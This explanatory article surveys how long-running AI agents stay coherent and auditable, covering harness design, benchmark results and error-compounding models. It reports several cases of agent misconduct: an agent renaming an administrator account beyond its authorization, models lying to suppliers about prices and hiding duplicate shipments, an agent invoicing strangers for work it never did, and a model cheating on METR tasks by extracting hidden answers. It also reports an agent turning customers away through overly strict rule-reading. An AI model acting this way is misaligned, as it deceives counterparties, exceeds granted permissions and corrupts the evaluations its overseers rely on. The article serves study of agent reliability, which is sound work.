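# Coherence and auditability of long sequences of decisions by autonomous agents

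## What do coherence and auditability mean for an agent that acts for a long time?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and operate other programs. A single agent may make thousands of these decisions in a row, and nobody checks each one. People who rely on the work need to know whether it is coherent and auditable. Coherence means that the agent's steps stay consistent with one goal, one evolving plan and the known facts. Auditability means that a person who was not present can establish from the record what the agent did, what information it acted on and who authorized it.

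### The agent loop

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, carries out actions such as opening a file or sending a message. According to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, the harness includes the control loop, the isolated environment in which tools run, the reading and writing of stored notes, and the logic for retries and recovery. Some researchers use "agent" to mean the model and harness together.

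*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message to the user, and the basic loop contains no separate test of whether the work is finished.

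Codex resends the history with every call, so the prompt must contain everything a decision should take into account. The prompt grows with each step, and Bolin points out that an agent making hundreds of tool calls can exhaust the context window. This window is the maximum number of tokens (pieces of words) the model can handle in one call, including both input and output. Harnesses deal with this limit partly by compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the history with a summary, and partly by letting the model keep notes outside the prompt.

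Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of developer documentation, shows how such notes work. The model can create, read, edit and delete files in a directory kept between sessions. A standard instruction tells it to check this directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context window may disappear at any moment. For software projects spanning several sessions, Anthropic recommends that the first session set up a progress log and a feature checklist, and that each later session begin by reading them. The model should mark a feature as complete only after an end-to-end test, because it will trust the log in later sessions.

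In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, a Claude model playing a Pokémon game keeps a file of lessons. One entry records that a certain wall is solid along a given stretch and includes the number of the step it refers to, 14,557. A person or model reading the note later can look up that step and see what the claim is based on. Researchers call this record of a claim's origin provenance.

### Long tasks, long contexts and long memories

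A step is one decision by the agent, together with the action it triggers and the result the agent sees. A run is one whole attempt at a task. Studies count differently. *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts every call to the model as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single count defines a long task, since a run can be long in tool calls, tokens, hours, sessions or the number of changes it makes to outside systems. It also distinguishes the length a task requires from the length of the agent's actual run. Repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into a run of eighty, so a high step count may mean that the agent is having trouble.

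Chen and colleagues distinguish the length of the task, the length of the context and the persistence of memory, which discussions of long-running agents often conflate. The length of the task is the number of decisions it requires. The length of the context is the amount of text that can be read in one call, which depends on the model and the software that serves it. Memory persists if information from one step or session is still available at a later one, which depends on the whole system. A long task, a long context and persistent memory can each occur without the other two.

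A task can take many steps without requiring an agent to keep a long history. In the Towers of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system, MAKER, that completed this solution without a mistake. Each call to a model covered a single move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. The model returned its move and the resulting arrangement, which went into the next prompt, so every call stayed short and no history of earlier moves accumulated. The method suits the puzzle because the prompt contains everything the next decision depends on, whereas a legal dispute or a half-finished piece of software can't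 be described so briefly.

A lawyer might give a model a contract of several hundred pages and ask one question about it. The context is long, but the task ends after one call, and if the next session retains nothing from this one, the system has no long-term memory either. In contrast, an example in the documentation on memory files involves few steps and little text but relies on stored information. A user asks for help responding to a customer-service ticket. The model opens its directory, finds the company's customer-service guidelines, which an earlier session could have saved, and offers to help write a response based on them once the user shares the details of the ticket.

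The distinction matters because different failures need different remedies. A larger context window does not help an agent that starts each session without notes, and better notes do not help one that misjudges its next action. Chen and colleagues report a recurring finding that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does.

### Coherence and drift

Chen and colleagues call an agent coherent if its actions remain consistent with a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan for reaching it. Because this representation can evolve, an agent is still coherent if it drops an approach after a test shows it to be hopeless, but not if it does so because the reasons for the approach are no longer in its context window. The definition must also require consistency with the known facts. Otherwise an agent could count as coherent while pursuing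 one goal by one plan, on a premise that its own observations had already refuted.

Drift is a gradual departure from the assigned goal or instructions, without any decision to abandon them. An agent can also lose coherence abruptly. For example, Xu and colleagues describe an agent that asked a simulated colleague whom it should introduce itself to next. The colleague recommended Chen Xinyi, but the agent then treated the task as finished and never wrote to her.

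### Fault, error and failure

Engineers had a vocabulary for breakdowns long before language models. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, separate three things that everyday speech calls "errors":

- A failure is an event: the service that a system delivers departs from correct service.
- An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
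- A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

Many errors stay inside the system and so cause no failure. A fault can also lie dormant until it produces an error and becomes active.

Suppose a web page lists an outdated price. The page is a dormant fault until an agent copies the price into its notes, which then contain an error. If the agent checks the price with the supplier before ordering, the error disappears and no failure follows. If it places the order at the wrong price, the failure may surface many steps after it copied the price.

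Wang and colleagues apply these terms to agents and point out a problem that is less severe in conventional software. An integrity check can confirm that nothing has altered a stored item, but not that the item is true, which depends on its source and meaning. An agent's notes, such as the outdated price, can therefore pass the check and still be false.

One way to define failure for an agent is to write the specification of a task as *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*), where *G* is the condition that must hold at the end, *I* is the set of conditions that must hold throughout, *A* is the set of authorized actions and *B* is the budget. The agent completes the task if *G* holds in the final state. It completes the task in compliance with policy only if, in addition, every action it took belongs to *A* and the conditions in *I* held wherever they applied, so an agent can reach its goal and still fail.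 The agent may also stop safely, which is a separate acceptable outcome, by abstaining or handing the matter to someone else in a way that the specification allows.

### The renamed account

A run that Wang and colleagues reconstruct from its published log shows how these ideas are connected. It comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues that places agents in an imaginary software company with internal websites for code, files, project management and chat. Language models play the agents' coworkers. The benchmark's agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so the run illustrates a kind of breakdown but does not measure how current agents perform.

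The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, on the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in to the chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename that account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. In each of the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the repository or started a server, and the account still had the wrong name.

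The log contains 201 events, 98 of them actions by the agent. Only two of those actions, changing the name on the account and messaging the wrong person, affected anything outside the agent and its harness. Models in the benchmark averaged roughly 15 to 40 calls per task, so this run was long for that setting, and most of it was waiting.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the agent's decision to rename an account when it could have searched the directory. The agent's working state then included the false belief that Alex Turner had received the question. Two of the observations the agent received contained evidence of the problem, but it did not notice and changed nothing. The visible failure was that the agent waited for 81 turns and the server never started. The rename also violated the specification, because the authorized actions did not include changes to the user directory. It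 would have been a violation even if Alex had replied, the server had started, and the agent had completed the task.

Whoever repairs such a system also has to decide what to call the fault, and people can disagree about what counts as "adjudged or hypothesized". An engineer in charge of permissions could reasonably say the fault was the administrator's login, because the rename would presumably have been impossible without it.

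The 81 turns of waiting shared a goal and a plan and conflicted only with the facts, but the run was still plainly incoherent. The decisive departure came in a single action near the start, so "drift" is the wrong word for it.

### Reconstructing a run and watching it live

The same run was auditable to a considerable degree. Researchers who had no part in it could read the log and establish which account the agent used, what it changed, whom it wrote to and what it had seen before each action. By comparing the actions with the task, they could determine that nothing in the assignment authorized the rename. Readers can also use the log to settle a disagreement about what the agent did. Xu and colleagues, in what appears to be an account of the same incident, write that the agent renamed another user, while Wang and colleagues conclude from the log that it renamed its own account.

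Reasons and causes are harder to recover than actions. Xu and colleagues explain the rename as a shortcut the agent took when it could not find the right person to ask. This explanation is plausible, but the sequence of events does not prove it. Wang and colleagues therefore mark each causal link in a reconstruction as observed, supported by an intervention, or hypothesized. An intervention would mean changing one step and rerunning the agent from there to see whether the outcome changes.

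A good record did not help the run while it was under way. Wang and colleagues distinguish verification, which assesses the validity and progress of the work and can still stop it, from audit, in which people review traces and incidents, assign responsibility and revise policy. A later reader has the whole record and knows the outcome, but can no longer prevent it. Someone who checked on the agent at its fortieth action would have seen it waiting for a colleague to answer, which is unremarkable. To notice the problem, they would have had to go back to the rename and compare the intended recipient with the actual one.

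Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service for hosting agents whose first design kept the harness, the session and the working environment in one container, a sealed-off software environment on a server. Engineers could watch a live stream of events, but a bug in the harness, a lost packet and a dead container all looked the same in it. To learn more, they had to open a command line inside the container, which often held users' data, so in practice they could not diagnose the problem. If the container failed, the session was lost, so an agent could have acted coherently throughout and still left no record to audit.

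The engineers then moved the session into a durable, append-only log outside the container and the harness. The harness writes events to this log during the run. After a crash, a new harness reads the log and resumes from the last event. It can also go back to the events that led up to a particular moment. Anthropic stresses that the log differs from the context window, because the harness may trim, summarize or rearrange events before the model sees them. A reviewer with a complete log may therefore still not know what the model saw when it made a given decision. To find out, the reviewer also needs the input that the harness built for that step, or enough information to rebuild it exactly.

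## How long can current agents stay on course?

Researchers have two ways to measure how long an agent stays on course. Some put it in charge of a small business and watch how long it keeps the business going. Others give it increasingly difficult tasks and find the level of difficulty at which it fails half the time. Agents have improved greatly on both measures since early 2025, but each also depends on abilities and habits that have little to do with coherence.

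### Vending-Bench in 2025

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is meant to test agents on a task that is hard only because it is long, with each decision being easy. The agent manages a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email, sets prices and collects the earnings. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula based on price, weekday, season and weather determines what customers buy. A sub-agent handles physical tasks, such as moving goods from storage into the machine.

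The harness shows the model the latest 30,000 tokens of the run and gives it three kinds of storage for notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. The score is the agent's final net worth, which includes cash and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

Each model had five runs, and results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged only $907 but was more reliable, increasing its net worth in four of five runs compared with Claude's three. Gemini 1.5 Flash's result came from one good run, and its other four failed within days.

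For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours and finished with $844, which beat every model's worst run. This is a little unfair to the models, because it compares a single human run with the worst of five. The person also covered only 67 simulated days, whereas o3-mini's longest run reached day 222. Afterwards, the person thought bankruptcy was very unlikely however often they played, which may well be right but wasn't tested.

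### Two breakdowns

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent treated its orders as delivered while they were still on the way, so the sub-agent found nothing to put in the machine and reported errors. The agent also treated ten days without sales as the condition for ending the run, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for the emergency contacts of a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives about an imminent collapse, and then declared the business closed.

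The $2 fee kept coming out of the account. The agent believed it had shut the business down, so it took the fee for theft and reported an "automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. When the harness sent its standard reminder to continue the mission, the agent answered, at message 391, that the business was dead and that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. The agent never went back to work, though the run continued to message 1,076.

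The worst run of o3-mini began with the same mistake about a delivery. The agent spent a long time looking for someone who could resolve the problem. Later it stopped issuing tool calls in the required format and instead wrote that it would now advance to the next day. Without a valid call the harness had nothing to execute, so no day passed. Each time the harness sent its reminder, the agent wrote nearly the same sentence again. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

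Both breakdowns began with the same small misreading, which Backlund and Petersson found in most of the failed runs. A supplier's confirmation email gave an expected date of arrival. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. Checking again the next morning would have corrected the error. A few agents recovered. One running on Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on an old email, realized the goods had arrived, restocked the machine and made some sales.

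### Did the context window fill up?

Running out of context does not seem to explain why the agents stopped selling. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the average day on which a model's 30,000-token window filled and the average day on which it stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped 51 days after its window filled, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before it filled. All the models could accept at least 100,000 tokens, so none came near its own limit. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger window did worse than agents with a smaller one.

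These results are good evidence that a growing prompt was not the only cause of the breakdowns, but weaker evidence about whether forgetting contributed. The harness drops the oldest messages once the context window is full, and seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, only after that had begun. A correlation across nine averages therefore cannot support the claim in the paper's summary that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits". The individual runs support it better. Sonnet's window took an average of 51 simulated days to fill, and its worst breakdown was over by day 18.

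### A simulated year

All of these models are now obsolete, and so is the test. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company that Backlund and Petersson founded, lengthens the run to a simulated year and adds obstacles. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to switch the terms of a deal. Deliveries come late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. The score is the bank balance on the last day. Because the rules and scoring have changed, the dollar amounts can't be compared with those of 2025.

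In September 2026 the six highest averages over five runs were these:

| Model | Balance after one year | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | ± $1,084 |

Later that month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models with six runs each. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, at an eighth of GPT-6 Astra's cost. Grok 4.7 made $10,537, and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5.

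Runs of the same model now vary much less than they did. The spread is about 7% of the average for GPT-6 Astra and about 19% for Claude Opus 5. Andon Labs also observes that the best models use tools at a consistent rate all year, with no sign of decline. In the 2025 test, every leading model used its tools much less after about 120 simulated days. This change is probably the clearest evidence that agents keep working longer than they used to. Steady tool use is still a weak measure of coherence, because an agent that checks its inbox every morning for a reply that will never come also uses its tools steadily.

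Five or six runs are too few to rule out rare but complete breakdowns. If an agent broke down completely in one run out of ten, there would still be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing no breakdown in five runs. Even if the true rate were 45%, all five runs would be free of breakdowns about one time in twenty. An operator planning to run hundreds of such agents would want to know that rate, which can't be determined from an average with a narrow spread.

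### What a profit measures

A bank balance measures coherence only indirectly, since an agent that kept perfect track of its plan but bargained timidly would score badly. Andon Labs says that the leading models work steadily and also find goods at good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by looking for better suppliers.

Some agents also trade dishonestly. Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but thirteen steps later told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. The supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes, as a standing policy, that it would hide duplicate shipments.

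Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. An agent that scales every price by the same factor and keeps to a dishonest policy for months is acting coherently, but its run still fails if the task specification forbids fraud. An agent can score well without being dishonest. According to Andon Labs, GPT-6 Astra made the most money and never lied.

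An agent can also end up with more money by doing nothing than by working. In the 2025 test, one message in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's breakdown listed $476 remaining, which matches the lowest net worth of its five runs. Four of the other eight models had a lower average net worth than that. They had bought stock and failed to sell enough of it, whereas an agent that refuses to work loses only $2 a day.

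The same thing happened with real money in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each invented and ran five businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a website and email, and no human was allowed to help. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, and had to deliver within 24 hours.

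After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money, a total of $2,742 excluding the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales. It spent little on advertising, declined to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but advertised heavily and lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost an average of $256 per business.

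Results varied within each model here too. The five GPT-6.2 Astra businesses lost between $18 and $254. One of Claude's, a same-day funeral program printing service, lost $503, the most of all 15, although Faisal reports that it brought in $338, nearly half of that model's revenue. A ranking by profit puts such a business last and an abandoned website near the top.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a rougher trial from September 2026 that had a similar outcome. Seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. The agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that providers blocked it, then began invoicing strangers for work it had not done, for more than $12,000 in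 total. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. That agent pursued its goal throughout but stopped observing limits that any employer would have taken for granted.

Three days of real trading is too short a time to reveal the kind of decline that the 2025 models showed after four simulated months. These two trials test whether an agent has a sensible idea, judges its customers correctly and knows when to spend, all of which it can get wrong on its first day.

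### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses tasks that end in a checkable result and sorts them by difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It uses an expert's estimate for some tasks that lack reliable times. The agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones.

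If *p* is the probability of success and *t* the human time, such a curve on a logarithmic time scale has the form

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* · ln(*T*₅₀ / *t*)

where *b* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *T*₅₀ the right side is zero and *p* is one half, so *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon. Putting *p* = 0.8 into the formula gives

*T*₈₀ = *T*₅₀ / 4^(1/*b*)

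With *b* = 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. With a flatter curve, *b* = 0.5, the 80% horizon is half an hour. The 99% horizon is more useful to someone who wants to leave an agent alone, and for *b* = 1 it is just under five minutes. METR does not report this figure. Measuring it accurately would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

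METR measures tasks in human hours because the measure is meant to reflect task difficulty. An agent's own working time would not work, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their speed depends on who hosts the model. Counting steps also has the flaw that a struggling agent takes more of them. METR requires a task to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

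So an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work unattended for eight hours. It also does not measure how many steps the agent completes before its first mistake, which is a separate quantity called horizon length.

The 50% success rate that defines an agent's horizon is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt would have a chance of changing the outcome only on that last third.

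### Too few long tasks

By early 2026 agents were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In January METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. In February it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval is wide because there are far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and because the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. In May METR warned that it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on this collection.

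On November 20, 2026, METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. However, the human times in the new collection are mostly estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the two-hour figure for GPT-5.

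Two outside analyses from the autumn of 2026 use METR's earlier data to examine how reliable the curve is. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drops the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he finds that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

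*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but this possible bias remains untested.

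The criticisms make the individual figures doubtful, and it is hard to tell from these data whether an agent's horizon is 20 hours or 60. But there is no serious doubt that horizons have grown rapidly and are many times longer than in early 2025.

### When the agent cheats

A fast-growing horizon also depends on what evaluators count as a success. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model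 it had evaluated with the same type of harness.

METR has no neutral way to score a run in which the model cheated. Counting it as a failure lowers the model's time horizon, perhaps below what it could have achieved honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes evidence about the tasks on which the model cheated, which may differ from the others. All three options also depend on reviewers having caught the cheating. METR adds that the wording of the harness's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so the set-up may partly explain the cheating rate.

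An agent that cheats may have pursued its goal for hours and found a way to reach it. An operator who looks only at the run's duration could mistake it for a long stretch of successful work, but an accountant or engineer who relied on the result would call it a failure.

### Minutes on real work

Horizons appear much shorter on real work inside the companies that build the models. In the week of METR's November update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks. Faisal also summarizes a comparison by Ramez Naam, an author and investor, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. At a success rate of 80%, Naam puts the horizon on real work at about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly five and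 11 hours. Naam also finds that the gap has about tripled since June.

Naam concludes that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. METR's own description of its method supports part of this. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and unwritten goals. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

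The size of the gap is uncertain because the figures may be based on different people's working times. METR times people who have never seen the project, whom it compares to a new hire or a freelancer. Suppose a repair takes such a person two hours and takes an employee who knows the code ten minutes. An agent that succeeds at such repairs 80% of the time has an 80% horizon of two hours based on the newcomer's time, but ten minutes based on the employee's. If the companies' figures are based on their own staff's times, this alone could account for a factor of about ten, with no difference in what the agent can do.

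The choice of 80% also matters. If success on messy work depends less on a task's length and more on whether the agent has understood what the employee wanted, success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and this flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Neither effect would explain why the gap has grown since June, and training is a likelier reason. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a program can check the answer. Models would then improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to put in a test.

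### Different work, different limits

How long agents can stay on course varies by field. METR has measured horizons in several other fields and found similar exponential growth from quite different starting points. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

The November update contains a few tasks from the difficult end of that range. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs good enough to use. Still, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There are few such judgment tasks, and their results are hard to quantify, so METR can't yet say whether ability on them doubles every few months as it does in programming.

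## Do small errors add up, and does each error make the next more likely?

METR's time horizons show that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but not why. The simplest explanation is that an agent with a small chance of a mistake at every step will probably make one if it takes enough steps. But one mistake may also make the next more likely, in which case mistakes accumulate faster than they would at a constant error rate.

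### A constant chance of a mistake

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that steps are independent of one another, and that a single mistake ruins the run. The chance of completing *t* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *t* times, or *p*ᵗ. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the horizon length:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula and point out how steeply it rises as *p* approaches 1. Rounded to whole steps, it gives these horizons:

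| Accuracy per step | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes its horizon, the length of task it can complete, ten times as long, though the gain looks negligible on a single-step test. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore make progress appear to be slowing when the horizon is growing quickly.

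Under the same formula, an agent can complete 5,000 steps half the time only if it makes no more than about 140 mistakes per million steps. To complete them 99% of the time, it can make only about two per million.

### Half-lives

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. An agent's hazard is its chance of failing in the next moment, given that it has not failed yet. If the hazard is constant, the agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

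If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord found that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. But the measured 80% horizons were shorter than a constant hazard predicts, at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons, according to the version of METR's paper titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

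In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis had persuaded him that a Weibull curve described the data better. Under this curve the success rate is

exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ)

where *λ* sets the time scale and *k* the direction of the hazard. The hazard is constant if *k* = 1, falls over time if *k* is smaller and rises if *k* is larger. The estimates were below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

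This change matters most to people who need high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours, its 99% horizon is about seven minutes under a constant hazard, but 25 seconds with *k* = 0.6. On very long tasks, the change raises the predicted success rate, from 6% to 20% for a 32-hour task. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives quite different results at these extremes, so the 99% horizons remain very uncertain.

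### Why a falling hazard may be an illusion

The hazard across a collection of tasks can fall over time even if no agent becomes more reliable as it works. Suppose that half the tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half a constant 10%. At the start, the average risk is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, the average risk among the surviving runs is only 1.5%, because the agent has already failed at nearly all the riskier tasks.

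Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of METR's type with a steepness *b* below 1 is compatible with a constant, falling or rising hazard inside each task. More data of the same kind would not show which is correct, because the tasks could always differ in a way that produces the same curve.

Repeated runs of the same task can help resolve this. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a task carry the same total risk as one run of a task that is twice as long and equally risky per minute. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four out of four runs should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Runs of the same task thus succeed or fail together more often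 than a constant hazard predicts, which suggests that the tasks differ greatly and that the hazard rises within each one.

Zhao's own estimates also suggest a rising hazard for most of the strongest models. In METR's newer data, however, the evidence for this disappears if the analysis includes only tasks that people were actually timed on. The evidence also depends on the assumption that the first half hour of a long task is as hard as a task that takes half an hour in total, which can't be tested with METR's data.

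### Mistakes in unfamiliar situations

Long before language models became agents, researchers studied how errors accumulate in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that such a program's total error can grow with the square of the length of the run.

Their argument runs as follows. In situations that the expert also encounters, the learner picks the wrong action with a small probability *ε*. But a wrong action may take it somewhere the expert never went. It has no example to follow there, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too. In a run of *T* steps, a mistake at the start then costs *T* steps, a mistake one step later costs *T* − 1, and so on. The expected total is at most

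*ε* · *T*(*T* + 1) / 2

With *ε* = 0.001, the worst case is about five wrong steps in a run of 100 steps and about 19 in a run of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of errors. A learner that always returned to the expert's path after one wrong step would average 0.1 wrong steps in the shorter run and 0.2 in the longer one.

A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy. The learner acts on its own, and the expert then labels the right action in each situation the learner reached, including those it reached by mistake. After the learner trains on these labels, its total error grows only in proportion to *T*, provided that a single mistake is easy to repair.

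Language models also begin by imitation, learning to predict text that others wrote. Reinforcement learning then trains them on their own outputs and can reward them for recovering from errors. The quadratic bound suggests that recovery could matter as much as accuracy, but it describes a worst case and doesn't predict how a particular model behaves.

### An agent that can recover

A simple model shows how much recovery matters. Suppose that an agent on course leaves it with probability *e* at each step, and an agent off course returns with probability *r*. If *x* is the chance of being on course now, the chance one step later is

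*x*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *x*)*r*

In the long run the two are equal, which gives *x* = *r*/(*e* + *r*).

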